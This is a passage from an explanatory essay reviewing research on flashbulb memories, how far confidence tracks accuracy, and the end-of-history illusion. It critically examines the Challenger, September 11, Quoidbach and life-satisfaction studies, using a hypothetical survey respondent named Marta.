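Harsch then tried to bring the original memories back. She had the students picture the surroundings, recall the event backwards and imagine how a friend might have heard the news, among other exercises. She also gave each student a hint based on their first account, then showed them that account in their own handwriting. None of those who had remembered wrongly said the original memory had come back. One student read that she had heard the news at a travel agency and still had no recollection of being there.

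Many students preferred their current version to the one they wrote the day after the explosion. Asked to explain the differences, 90% appealed to what they knew about their lives at the time. One could not believe that his roommate had told him, because the roommate was hardly ever there that semester. This reasoning resembles Ross's account of how people reconstruct old attitudes, which also starts from how things usually are. Most students gave several explanations. Fifteen percent said the mistake must be in what they had written, while more than half admitted that the earlier version had to be right even though they couldn't remember it.

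Marta might react to her old survey form in the same way. She could accept from the circled 3 that she used to oppose the charge, but she probably wouldn't remember opposing it.

Many of the wrong memories were probably real memories of a different moment. The day after the explosion, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television, and by 1988, 45% did. Most people who heard the news in a corridor presumably watched the explosion on television afterwards, and some later mistook that more striking scene for the moment they first heard. A confident memory can therefore be right about a scene but wrong about when it happened. If Marta clearly remembers defending the charge at a dinner party, the party may well have taken place, but six years ago rather than ten.

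### September 11 and an ordinary event

The Challenger study did not compare flashbulb memories with ordinary ones, so it could not show whether flashbulb memories are less accurate or whether people are merely more confident in them. *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (Talarico and Rubin, 2003) made this comparison. On September 12, 2001, 54 Duke University students wrote down how they had heard about the attacks the day before. They also described an everyday event from the preceding few days, such as a party or an evening of studying, and gave it a short label that the researchers later used to remind them of it.

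Each student returned once, after 1, 6 or 32 weeks, and described both events again. Talarico and Rubin counted the details that matched the first account and those that contradicted it. Over time, matching details decreased and contradictions increased, at about the same rate for both events.

The students rated their memories of the everyday event as less vivid over time, and their belief that things had happened as they remembered also fell. For September 11, both ratings stayed high. The students knew that their memories of the everyday event were fading, but did not notice that their memories of the attacks were fading too.

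One reason for this confidence may be repetition. The students said they had thought and talked about hearing the news more than about the everyday event, with average ratings of 5.23 and 2.46 on a seven-point scale. Those who had gone over the September 11 memory more often in the first day also tended to believe in it more at the later session. None of the first-day ratings, including how strong their emotions were, predicted how consistent their September 11 accounts would be.

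The study had 18 students at each interval, so it could have missed a modest difference in consistency. The students also chose the everyday event themselves, and probably picked something fairly memorable. But *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy* (Talarico and Rubin, 2007) found the same pattern over a full year.

### Ten years of answers

A much larger study began with a survey handed out in several American cities in the week after the attacks. The researchers surveyed the same people again 11, 35 and 119 months after September 11. Six questions covered how people learned of the attacks: the source of the news, where they were, what they were doing at the time and just before, whom they first spoke to, and how they felt. An answer counted as consistent if it matched the one from the first survey.

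Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2009), in *Long-term memory for the terrorist attack of September 11*, give the results for the 391 people who completed the first three surveys:

| | After 11 months | After 35 months |
|---|---|---|
| All six answers, share consistent with the first survey | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Own emotional reaction, share consistent with the first survey | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Facts about the attacks, share correct | 0.77 | 0.78 |
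| Confidence in the six answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.41 | 4.25 |

Most errors in people's memories of hearing about the September 11 attacks appeared within a year. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) report in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* that, among the 202 people who completed all four surveys, consistency was still about 0.6 after ten years, and confidence had not fallen. Among the 92 people who rated their confidence in the last survey, its correlation with consistency was only 0.07. Nearly everyone was confident (87% gave an average rating of at least 4), so confidence could hardly have distinguished consistent memories from inconsistent ones.

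Errors sometimes appear later. Hirst and colleagues cite a study of memories of the O. J. Simpson verdict in which about 10% contained major distortions after 15 months and more than 40% did after 32 months.

#### Errors that people repeated

People who gave an inconsistent answer at 11 months were about 15 percentage points more likely to repeat it at 35 months than to return to their original answer. Among errors that people had already repeated once, that gap grew to about 49 points in the final survey. One participant wrote in the first survey that she had learned of the attacks from the *Today* show, but in each of the next three surveys she wrote that a girl had come into her dorm room and told her.

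So a person who has told the same story for nine years may be repeating an error from the first year. The same could happen with an attitude. If Marta's friends confirm that she has said for years that she always supported the charge, their account shows only that her story has not changed recently.

Errors about the attacks themselves, by contrast, were often corrected. After 11 months, only 60% of the 202 participants knew where President Bush had been at the time. By the third survey, 85% did. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* had come out three months earlier and shown Bush in a Florida classroom. Of the people who had been wrong in the second survey, 65% were right in the third, compared with 11% who had corrected their error over the previous interval. The improvement was greater among people who had seen the film.

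No film shows where a person was standing when she heard the news, or what she used to think about road charges, so errors in either memory are less likely to be corrected.

#### Remembering one's own reaction

People remembered their emotional reaction less consistently than the other details. Consistency for emotion was 0.42 after 11 months and 0.37 after 35 months, while the average for the other five details was about 0.67 and 0.61. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because participants described their emotions in their own words, and someone who felt both shocked and sad could truthfully give either answer.

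Emotion ratings, which don't depend on free wording, gave a similar result. Participants had rated the strength of six emotions, including sadness, anger and fear. Hirst and colleagues correlated each person's ratings in the first survey with the same person's ratings in later ones. The average correlation was 0.48 after 11 months and 0.42 after 35 months.

The correlation of 0.93 between reported and remembered feelings about the 2016 election need not contradict the September 11 figures, because it compares people with one another, and some were delighted by the result while others were appalled. The September 11 figures compare six unpleasant emotions within one person. People apparently remember that they felt terrible, but are much less able to say whether they were more angry than afraid. They may fill in those details from what they now think of the event.

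Marta's memory of her old opinion may be similar. She could be right that she disliked the charge but wrong about whether her reason was principle or the bill, and she may feel equally sure of both.

### A consistent story can be false

All of these studies compare a later account with an earlier one that may itself be wrong, a problem Curci and Conway stress. Talarico and Rubin call consistency necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, since two accounts that agree may both be false.

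Hirst and colleagues recruited people for the first survey six to ten days after the attacks and gave them a week to fill it in. Researchers disagree about whether that was soon enough. Some participants may already have misremembered, and if they repeated the mistake later, the study counted them as consistent and so overstated their accuracy. It may also have understated the accuracy of people who filled in the first form carelessly but remembered correctly later.

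Careless first answers probably explain few of the errors in the Challenger study. A student in a hurry might leave things out, but would be unlikely to invent a religion class. Careless answers also can't easily explain Talarico and Rubin's main result. Mistakes in the answers students gave on September 12 would lower the consistency of both memories, but would not keep students' belief in one high while their belief in the other fell.

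Neisser had a consistent memory of hearing about the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and he did not question it for a long time. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, he remembered listening to a baseball game when an announcer broke in with the news, then running upstairs to tell his mother. He realized much later that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. Other psychologists have since pointed out that a football game between teams called the Giants and the Dodgers was on the radio that day. He may have been right about everything except the sport, but being certain of the memory did not help him find that error.

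### Where confidence is a good guide

Confidence can be a sign of accuracy. The best-known example is a witness who picks a suspect out of a police lineup. In 2017, John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed the research and concluded that a highly confident witness is usually right under certain conditions, although psychologists had long told courts that a witness's confidence means little. The lineup has to be fair, with only one suspect, who does not stand out from the others. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is, and should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. Most importantly, the police should record the witness's confidence at the first identification.

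Confidence at the trial, months later, is much less informative. By then the witness may have heard that she picked the man the police suspected and seen his face several times. This can make her more certain without making her original choice more accurate. Hirst and colleagues note more generally that even in the laboratory, something that changes confidence need not change accuracy in the same way.

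The September 11 participants were more like the witness at the trial, because they had been talking about the day for months. Among those who completed all four surveys, people who had followed the news or discussed the attacks more were somewhat more confident during the first three years, but they were no more consistent. After ten years, people who had lived in New York City at the time of the attacks rated their confidence at 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for the others, although their accounts matched their first ones no better than the others' did. Hirst and colleagues suggest that New Yorkers may have felt that they ought to remember.

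Confidence is therefore more informative when a person reports it early, before others have commented and before she has told the story many times, and when she doesn't strongly expect that she should remember. The everyday events in Talarico and Rubin's study met some of these conditions, and people's belief in their memories of those events fell as the details disappeared. The lineup has the further advantage that the witness only has to recognize a face in front of her.

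### When someone says they have always thought so

Marta's recollection meets few of these conditions. Ten years have passed, nobody asked her at the start how well she would remember, and she can construct an answer from her present opinion. She can't rely on recognition either, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments accepted about half of the altered answers a few minutes after giving the real ones.

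None of the flashbulb studies measured memories of attitudes, but in the Dutch panel and the study of the 2016 election, people who were more confident in their memories were somewhat more accurate. So a confident memory of a past attitude is slightly better evidence than an unsure one from someone in the same position.

How well confidence indicates accuracy probably depends on the attitude. Marta has seldom thought about road charges, so her confidence may have faded along with the memory, as it did for the students' parties. If she says she isn't sure, the interviewer should believe her. But someone who says he has always opposed war may have told himself and others so for decades. That repetition would make him confident whether or not the claim is true, so his confidence is almost no evidence for it.

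Even if a vivid memory of marching in a demonstration at 20 is accurate, it shows at most what he thought that day. He says "always," which also covers every year since.

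## The end-of-history illusion in one-time surveys

A man who says he has always opposed war probably expects to keep opposing it. Quoidbach and colleagues checked such expectations by asking older people how much they had changed, which was quicker than waiting to see whether the expectations came true. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68.

### The same ten years from both ends

A 30-year-old woman predicts how much she will change by 40, and a 40-year-old woman reports how much she has changed since 30. Both describe the years from 30 to 40, so if people predict and remember accurately, the two amounts should match on average. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people at each age with the reports of people ten years older, for 41 overlapping decades of life, from 18–28 to 58–68.

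For the personality study, 7,519 adults rated themselves on a short questionnaire covering five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They were then randomly assigned to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers averaged the absolute differences between the two sets of ratings across the five traits. Another 2,717 people did the same for the importance of ten values, including security, success and hedonism.

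Another 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. They said whether each had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same in ten years, and the researchers counted the "different" answers.

In all three studies, the predictors expected less change than people ten years older reported. The table gives the gap as a standardized regression coefficient, without the minus sign. The coefficient would be 0 if predictors and reporters gave the same answers on average.

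| Study | Participants | Gap, everyone | Gap, men | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Values | 2,717 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Judging by the squared coefficients, whether people were asked about the future or the past accounted for roughly 21% of the variation in their answers about values, 4% for preferences and 2% for personality. Older people reported and predicted less change than younger ones in every study. The gap between reported and predicted change narrowed with age for values and preferences, but remained even among the oldest participants.

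The participants came through the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a French television programme, so they were not a representative sample of any country. At least 80% in each of the three studies were women. They were unpaid, but the researchers promised them feedback about their well-being. People who visit a website about happiness may be unusually inclined to think that they have changed a lot for the better.

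The size of the gap also depended on choices in the analysis. In their supplement, Quoidbach and colleagues explain that the preference questions originally had four possible answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". The gap was 0.06 on that scale and 0.19 after they reduced the answers to "same" or "different" and left out a question about favourite films, which more than 200 people had not answered.

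The supplement's count of participants by age looks garbled too. For the values study, it lists exactly as many reporters as predictors at each of the 31 ages from 28 to 58, which random assignment would almost never produce. The entries for that study total about 7,400 people and those for preferences about 2,900, so the two headings were probably swapped. Quoidbach and colleagues put their raw data in a public archive, where anyone can check the counts.

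### Paying for a concert in ten years

In a smaller study, Quoidbach and colleagues tried to show that the illusion costs people money. They recruited 170 adults through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Some named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years, an average of $129. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week, an average of $80. The researchers concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy their present tastes.

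Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that it is fair to compare what people would pay to see an old favourite band now with what they would pay to see a current favourite in ten years. People looking back know things about their old favourite band that nobody can know about a current one. For example, they may have seen the band several times already, or its later albums may have been bad. It would have helped to ask a third group what they would pay to see their current favourite next week. If they said $200, people offering $129 for a concert in ten years would already be allowing for a considerable loss of interest.

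### Who made the mistake

A gap between the change 30-year-olds predict and the change 40-year-olds report doesn't show which group is wrong. The 30-year-olds may expect too little change, or the 40-year-olds may remember too much. The panel surveys suggest that people are unlikely to overestimate how much their political opinions have changed, but they may overestimate changes in their personality. Most people think it better to be conscientious than careless, and people tend to judge their distant past selves harshly on qualities like that.

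Quoidbach and colleagues therefore measured real change using a study of 3,808 American adults who had filled in a personality questionnaire in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. Because that questionnaire used different scales from their own, they compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of answers agree. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, so a higher correlation means less change.

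The agreement between the two sets of American answers was 0.52. In the French sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. The figure for remembered personality nearly matched the measured American one, so the researchers concluded that people had been fairly accurate when reporting their past personalities but not when predicting their future ones.

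This comparison is weaker than it looks. The Americans were seven years older on average than the French participants, and 55% of the Americans were women, compared with 80% of the French. Agreement of this kind also depends on how much people within a sample differ from one another, so the same amount of change can produce different figures in different groups.

Measurement error matters more. The Americans answered twice, ten years apart, while the French participants answered in one sitting, so the error probably made the Americans look more changeable.

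To see how much this could matter, suppose that the errors within one sitting correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier example about Markus's panel, and that both questionnaires are equally reliable. Molouki and colleagues gave two short personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The one that Quoidbach and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.92, and a shorter one had 0.80. Removing the error gives these figures:

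| | As published | Reliability of 0.92 | Reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured (United States) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Remembered (France) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Predicted (France) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

At the higher reliability, predictors still expect too little change, but reporters also remember too much. At the lower reliability, predictors are nearly right, and reporters' errors account for most of the gap. Choosing between these columns requires knowing how reliable the American questionnaire was over a short interval.

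The preference study was meant to avoid the problem, since people were expected to remember who their best friend was. They probably do, but Jarrett points out that the paper offers no evidence that people remember their old tastes accurately. The trouble with the film question suggests that some tastes are hard to recall.

Another study ruled out the possibility that predictors and reporters understood words like "agreeable" differently. The researchers had 613 people aged 28 to 58 both remember and predict, and the gap remained. None of these designs can rule out an effect of history. The 40-year-olds described the decade before 2011 and the 30-year-olds the decade after it, and the two decades may not have changed people equally.

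### When "no change" is the right prediction

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made the most damaging criticism in a blog post a day after the paper appeared. The post, listed in doc.surf's *End of history illusion*, has a title ending "absolute value is not linear!" His point was that the size of the average change is not the same as the average size of the changes.

Suppose 100 people aged 30 all rate themselves 4 on a seven-point scale of extraversion. Each knows that they will have moved one point by age 40, and that up and down are equally likely. They all predict the middle value, 4, just as Marta would answer 6 if she expected a 5 or a 7. The researcher records a predicted change of zero.

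Ten years later, 50 of them are at 3 and 50 are at 5. They all correctly remember having been at 4, so the average reported change is one point. The average predicted change was zero, so the two differ by a point even though everyone forecast as well as possible and remembered perfectly.

Knowing which direction is more likely doesn't help predictors much. If someone who now gives a rating of 4 has a 60% chance of moving up to 5 and a 40% chance of moving down to 3, the best guess is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. The predicted change is then 0.2, but the actual change is still 1. In general, if c is the present rating and X is the uncertain future one, predictors report |E(X) − c| and reporters report E|X − c| on average. |E(X) − c| is never larger than E|X − c|, and the two are equal only when a person is sure not to move up or sure not to move down.

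This applies to the main personality study, to the 613 people who both remembered and predicted, and to the values study, which had the largest gap. It also applies to the correlation of 0.65, because people who don't know which way they will change will predict ratings close to their present ones.

A version of the objection also applies to preferences, even though they have no up or down. If Marta thinks there is a 40% chance that she will have a new favourite food in ten years, and the same for music, holidays, hobbies and her best friend, her best answer to each question is "same". She therefore predicts no changes, even though she should expect two on average. The original four-point scale let people express some doubt, and on that scale the gap shrank to a third of its published size. Big Think added a postscript on Ellenberg's argument to its article about the study, explaining that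 someone can expect to change a lot and still answer "no" to every specific question without bias.

Two of the studies avoid the problem that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. In the concert study, people unsure of their future tastes should offer less for a concert far in the future, whichever way those tastes might go. In a separate survey, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or would change over the next ten. People can say how much they expect to change even if they don't know in which direction. Again, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported.

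That result is the best evidence in the paper, although the question is vague. Some people may have answered it by picturing themselves in ten years and noticing that the picture looked familiar, so their answers would again reflect a best guess rather than how much change they expected. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* agrees with Ellenberg and reports that readers of his blog reanalysed the public data, as far as the data allowed, and found that the effect largely disappeared. It still calls the basic idea plausible, but says any real effect is probably much smaller and more fragile than the published one.

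### Why people might expect to stay the same

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes but say their data can't establish either. One is that people have a flattering view of themselves. Most think their personalities are attractive and their values admirable, so they see little reason to change. They also like to believe that they know themselves, and expecting their tastes to change would threaten that belief. Jarrett objects that this explanation ignores the many people who are full of self-doubt.

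The other possible explanation is that imagining a new self is harder than remembering an old one, and people mistake the difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. Winkielman and Schwarz's study of childhood memories gives this some support, because participants drew conclusions about their childhoods from how hard it was to recall twelve events.

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had already described a related error in 2003 and called it projection bias. They proposed that people predict their future enjoyment as a mixture of what they will really feel and what they feel now:

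predicted u = (1 − α) · u(c, s′) + α · u(c, s)

Here u(c, s) is the enjoyment a person gets from c when in state s. The present state is s and the future state is s′. α ranges from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes future feelings will match present ones.

To apply the formula to the concert study, suppose that a fan would pay $150 to see her favourite band next week and will value a ticket at $80 in ten years. If α is 0.7, she predicts that she will value it at 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 150 = $129. The $150 is made up, because the researchers didn't ask what fans would pay to see a current favourite band next week.

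Applied to attitudes, the formula makes predicted change equal to (1 − α) times the real change. The formula for reconstructing the past is very similar: if people assume stability and their surviving memory is accurate, remembered change is w times the real change, where w is the weight they give to memory. Present attitudes bias both predictions and memories, so predictors will expect less change than reporters remember only if 1 − α is smaller than w. That is plausible, since people remember something of their past attitudes but have no such evidence about their future ones.

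The lack of traces is also a problem for the formula, which assumes that people partly know how they will feel. That is reasonable for a shopper who has just eaten and knows in principle that she will be hungry tomorrow, but less so for Marta, whose opinion about road charges in ten years depends on things that haven't happened yet.

### Predictions about other people

If people predict no change in themselves only because they can't tell which way they will change, they should also predict no change in a stranger. In *You'll change more than I will*, Renoult, Kopp and colleagues asked 134 University of Ottawa students, with an average age of 19, about tastes whose likely direction of change with age is fairly obvious. Twelve were typical of young people, such as Top 40 music and adventure holidays, and twelve of old people, such as jazz and bridge. The students rated how much they liked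 each thing now and how much they would like it at 70, on a seven-point scale. They did the same for an unnamed person of their own age and sex, and also rated how much a 70-year-old likes each thing today.

| | Now | At 70 | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things for the young, self | 4.88 | 3.34 | −1.54 |
| Things for the young, peer | 5.56 | 3.31 | −2.25 |
| Things for the old, self | 3.81 | 4.52 | +0.71 |
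| Things for the old, peer | 3.58 | 4.86 | +1.28 |

The students expected to change a good deal, which does not quite fit the end-of-history illusion, but they expected their peers to change more. For youthful tastes, this difference arises entirely because students believed they already liked such things less than other young people did. Their forecasts for themselves and their peers at age 70 were practically identical. Bridge and jazz were the only items for which they also expected to differ from their peers at 70.

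The students thought that today's 70-year-olds like youthful things less (2.57) and old people's things more (5.40) than they or their peers ever would. Renoult and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate change even in others. They rejected the idea that students were allowing for differences between generations, because such differences should have lowered the ratings of everything on the list. But people who grow up with Top 40 music may still like it at 70, just as today's old people may have liked jazz since they were young. That would raise the ratings of youthful things and lower those of old people's things, as the students predicted.

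A later study by some of the same researchers, *Predicting our own and others' future preferences*, added predictions about a close friend or relative. For tastes relevant to old age, participants predicted the least change for themselves, more for the friend or relative, and the most for a generic peer.

Children show a similar difference. *Forever young* (2024) reports two studies of 256 children aged 4 to 11, who accepted that they had changed but did not expect to change in future. The pattern held even when the same child answered questions about both past and future. It disappeared in a third study, where 83 children answered questions about other people. Ellenberg's objection does not easily explain that result, because a child should be at least as unsure how someone else will change. Self-flattery, the wish to know oneself, and having one's own present tastes constantly in mind all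 fit it better.

Memory may help correct the end-of-history illusion. *Anchored in the present* reports four experiments with 233 children, in which preschoolers predicted their futures more accurately after being confronted with their pasts. But memory would not help an adult who wrongly recalls his old views as the same as his present ones.

### Britain, China, Japan and the United States

Later surveys have looked for the gap in other groups. Van Ryzin (2016) found it in the work motivations of public service professionals. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found it among British students but not among Chinese students in Macau. The table shows the average change in ratings over ten years, with the signs dropped.

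| | Remembered change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, British | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| Personality, Chinese | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Values, British | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Values, Chinese | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The two groups predicted nearly the same amount of change but remembered different amounts, which suggests that the British gap has more to do with remembered change than with predicted change. Guo and Spina say that Westerners may be overestimating their past change, though the researchers had no record of it to check.

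Unlike Quoidbach and colleagues, Guo and Spina compared the memories and predictions of people of the same age. The students were about 20, so those looking back ten years were comparing themselves with who they were at ten. People change more between 10 and 20 than between 20 and 30, which could explain some of the gap between remembered and predicted change among the British students. In a further study with an interval of one year, British students again remembered more change than they predicted (4.87 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale) and Chinese students did not (4.39 against 4.36), but the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

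Guo and Spina's explanation is that a decade ago feels more distant to British people than to Chinese people, and that people infer more change from more distance. The British students did rate their past selves as further away, but felt distance explains at most a small part of the British gap between past and future, since it accounted for 0.08 points and left 0.64 unexplained. A measure of how far the students flattered themselves didn't explain the cultural difference either.

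Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans with Japanese people. According to Young's *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (2021), they analysed existing answers from about 5,000 middle-aged people on topics such as life satisfaction, family relationships and work, then surveyed about 1,600 more people on personality. On life satisfaction, family and work, both groups reported more past change than they predicted for the future, and the gap was larger among Americans. Americans also tended to see their pasts as worse than the present, while the Japanese tended to remember theirs as better.

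There was some evidence of self-flattery here. Americans with higher self-esteem reported more past change in personality, and people who felt they knew themselves well predicted less future change. This fits the two motives that Quoidbach and colleagues proposed, although self-esteem seems to have affected people's view of the past rather than their forecasts.

### Changes people do expect

People's answers also look less like an illusion when researchers record the direction of each change as well as its size. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 934 people in four studies to rate the importance of their values in the past, present and future. In the first study, 124 British students expected ambition and wealth to keep becoming more important to them, without levelling off. The same was true of values such as creativity and adventure.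 The students also expected helpfulness and honesty to become more important, but by less than they reported for the past. Of the four sets of values, only this one showed the end-of-history pattern.

The students also expected concern for themselves and concern for others to grow together, although when people's values change, one usually grows as the other shrinks. The students may have been too optimistic, but they did predict change. The layout may have encouraged them to predict a trend, since the three ratings stood side by side.

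When people expect to stay the same, they are sometimes right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the last ten years and expected neither trait to change over the next ten. For openness, this expectation roughly matches the known pattern, in which the trait on average rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age.

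This explanation applies best to surveys that ask people of one age about both their past and their future. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing younger people's predictions with older people's reports about the same years of life. Even in that comparison, people who know the average trend for their age will predict that trend, while the older people will report their own ups and downs around it, so the older people will still seem to have changed more.

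## Studies that followed people to see whether they changed as they predicted

The direct way to test whether people change as they predict is to record their predictions, wait, and ask them again. Comparing 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories is a substitute for this. Lowenthal and Loewenstein ran the direct test on political attitudes in 1996 and published the results in 2001, twelve years before the end-of-history illusion was named.

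### Pennsylvania voters before an election

In mid-August 1996, students telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania, and they called the same people again in mid-October. Of the 219 people who completed the first interview, 163 completed the second. Respondents rated five things from 0 to 100: their support for handing responsibility for welfare to the states, how much the environment mattered to them, their approval of President Bill Clinton, their support for his Republican challenger Bob Dole, and the importance of whatever they considered the nation's biggest problem.

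After each rating, the interviewer asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the rating would be at least 10 points higher or lower in two months. This wording avoids Ellenberg's objection to the later surveys, because a voter who expects her opinion of Dole to change but can't tell in which direction can still answer 80.

In October the voters rated everything again and said whether they thought their views had changed on the first four topics.

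| | Rating moved by 10 points or more | Predicted a change | Recalled a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 55% | 29% | 14% |
| Environment | 47% | 18% | 11% |
| Clinton | 53% | 28% | 23% |
| Dole | 48% | 32% | 26% |
| Biggest problem | 52% | 25% | not asked |

About half of the ratings changed, and most people had predicted no change. The middle column is a crude measure, though, because Lowenthal and Loewenstein counted voters as predicting a change only if they put the chance at 50% or more. A voter who gave a 40% chance of change on all five topics and then changed on two would have predicted the right number of changes, but she would be counted as predicting none.

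Their tables don't give the average chance of a change that voters named, which would settle the matter, but other figures nearly do. Across the five topics, voters put the chance below 50% on 505 occasions, and 46% of those ratings then moved by 10 points or more. These forecasts could have been right on average only if nearly all of them were in the forties. On welfare, 54% of such ratings moved that much, which is more than any set of forecasts below 50% could match. So voters did expect their ratings to move less than they did.

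Voters could also predict, to a small extent, whether their ratings would change. When they put the chance of a change at 50% or more, the rating changed 62% of the time. But even voters who correctly predicted a change seldom got its direction right.

Their memories were worse. In October, between 75% and 89% of voters, depending on the topic, said they had not changed. Across the four topics combined, voters reported a change for 21% of the ratings that had changed and 20% of those that had not. After only two months, then, their reports of change were almost useless for telling whether their ratings had changed.

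The wording may be part of the explanation. The August question was about the rating, and the October question was about the voter's support or approval. Someone whose rating went from 60 to 70 could truthfully say that she supported Clinton no more than before.

#### How much of it was noise

Lowenthal and Loewenstein admitted that measurement error could contribute to their result or even explain it. They gave three reasons for thinking that much of the change was real:

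- People who started at the extremes of the scale moved least, and pure noise should not depend on the starting point.
- Predicted change went with actual change on some topics.
- Most people named a different biggest problem in October, and that measure doesn't depend on comparing ratings.

None of these is very strong. A person who answers 0 or 100 probably has a definite opinion, and can only err in one direction. A voter who knows she is picking a number almost at random has good reason to predict that her answer will change. Someone equally worried about crime and drugs might name either on any given evening.

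Clinton's ratings moved by 11.6 points on average. By the noise formula, errors with a standard deviation of about 10 points would produce that average even if nobody had changed their mind, and ratings with that much error could still have a reliability of 0.87. But errors of that size would hardly ever move a rating by 50 points, and 7% of all the ratings moved at least that far. Some voters presumably did change their minds, unless they misunderstood the question in one of the interviews.

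Lowenthal and Loewenstein worried that voters who don't know how temporary their views are might pass drastic laws in referendums. Their data are fairly reassuring, because individual changes mostly cancelled out and the average rating moved by less than 4 points on every topic.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

The next large test followed people for much longer, but it measured life satisfaction instead. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used Midlife in the United States, a survey of American adults with three waves about nine years apart. In all three waves, 2,390 people answered the relevant questions. Their average age at the second wave was 55. They rated their current lives from 0 (the worst life possible) to 10 (the best), and also rated their lives ten years earlier and as they expected them to be ten years later.

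| Average rating | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given at the time | 7.91 | 7.98 | 7.94 |
| Recalled or forecast at the second wave | 7.45 | 7.98 | 8.20 |

On average, people thought their lives had been improving and would keep improving, but the ratings they gave at the time stayed flat. People under 60 generally expected too much improvement, while people over 60 expected a decline that on average did not happen. Harris and Busseri concluded that, contrary to the end-of-history illusion, most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

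Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average life satisfaction can stay flat while individuals change a great deal, because rises and falls cancel out. They compared the size of predicted and experienced changes, ignoring direction, in 3,909 people over both nine-year intervals. Experienced changes were larger by 0.15 points on the scale from 0 to 10, a statistically significant difference.

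Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the direction of change matters as well as its size. In their own sample, they too found that absolute change was larger than people had predicted, 0.97 points against 0.82. When they counted gains as positive and losses as negative, the gap reversed, and people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got. Marta and Tomas's answers in the made-up survey show the same reversal.

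Busseri and Harris also counted individuals and found that 36% had expected too little absolute change, 38% were exactly right and 26% had expected too much. They took this as evidence that the illusion describes a minority. But 74% were either right or expected too little, so the count supports their view less clearly than they suggest. Among those who were wrong, 58% had expected too little change, as the illusion implies.

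Absolute change is the fairer test because the illusion is about how much people change. But the gap between predicted and actual absolute change is small. It would be the same size if 15 people in 100 changed by one point more than they predicted and everyone else predicted the size of their change exactly.

#### How little error would produce the gap

Suppose people had no illusion and their real changes averaged 0.82 points, as they predicted. How much measurement error would raise the recorded average to 0.97?

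1. Dividing each average by about 0.80, as the noise formula implies, gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the real changes and 1.22 for the recorded ones.
2. The error adds 2s² to the variance of the change, so 1.22² = 1.03² + 2s².
3. Solving this gives s = 0.46.

An error of less than half a point on an eleven-point scale would therefore create the whole gap. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.41, so a reliability of 0.89 would allow that much error.

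This assumes that the predicted change contains no noise, which is too generous. People gave their present rating and their forecast in the same sitting, so the two errors probably cancel only in part. If the errors correlate at r, noise adds 2s² to the variance of the recorded change and 2s²(1 − r) to that of the predicted change, a difference of 2s²r. With r at 0.5, s has to be about 0.65, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.79.

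That is still an ordinary figure. The shorter personality questionnaire that Molouki and colleagues tested had a reliability of 0.80 with one question for each trait, and the life-satisfaction rating is also a single question. Noise can explain the gap only if the errors within one sitting are related, which seems likely for ratings people give one after another. Unrelated errors would inflate both averages equally. The calculation is rough, because people answer in whole numbers and many gave the same number twice. Ellenberg's objection also applies here and could account for some of the gap without any noise.

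Noise alone does not explain how the gap varied with age. Busseri and Harris found a gap of 0.15 points for people in their 40s, 0.21 in their 50s and 0.27 in their 60s, but people in their 30s and those over 70 had predicted slightly more change than they experienced. The young probably predicted enough improvement, and the old enough decline, to match the recorded change. The pattern also differs from the 2013 surveys, in which the gap for values and preferences was widest among the young.

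A table of correlations that neither side discussed shows that people's ratings of their present lives predicted who would be most satisfied nine years later better than their forecasts did. Ratings at the third wave correlated at 0.52 with the ratings people had given their present lives nine years earlier, but only at 0.36 with their forecasts. Present ratings were also a better guide to the past than memories were. Ratings from the first wave correlated at 0.46 with how people rated their present lives at the second wave, and at 0.39 with what they remembered.

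### Life satisfaction and values

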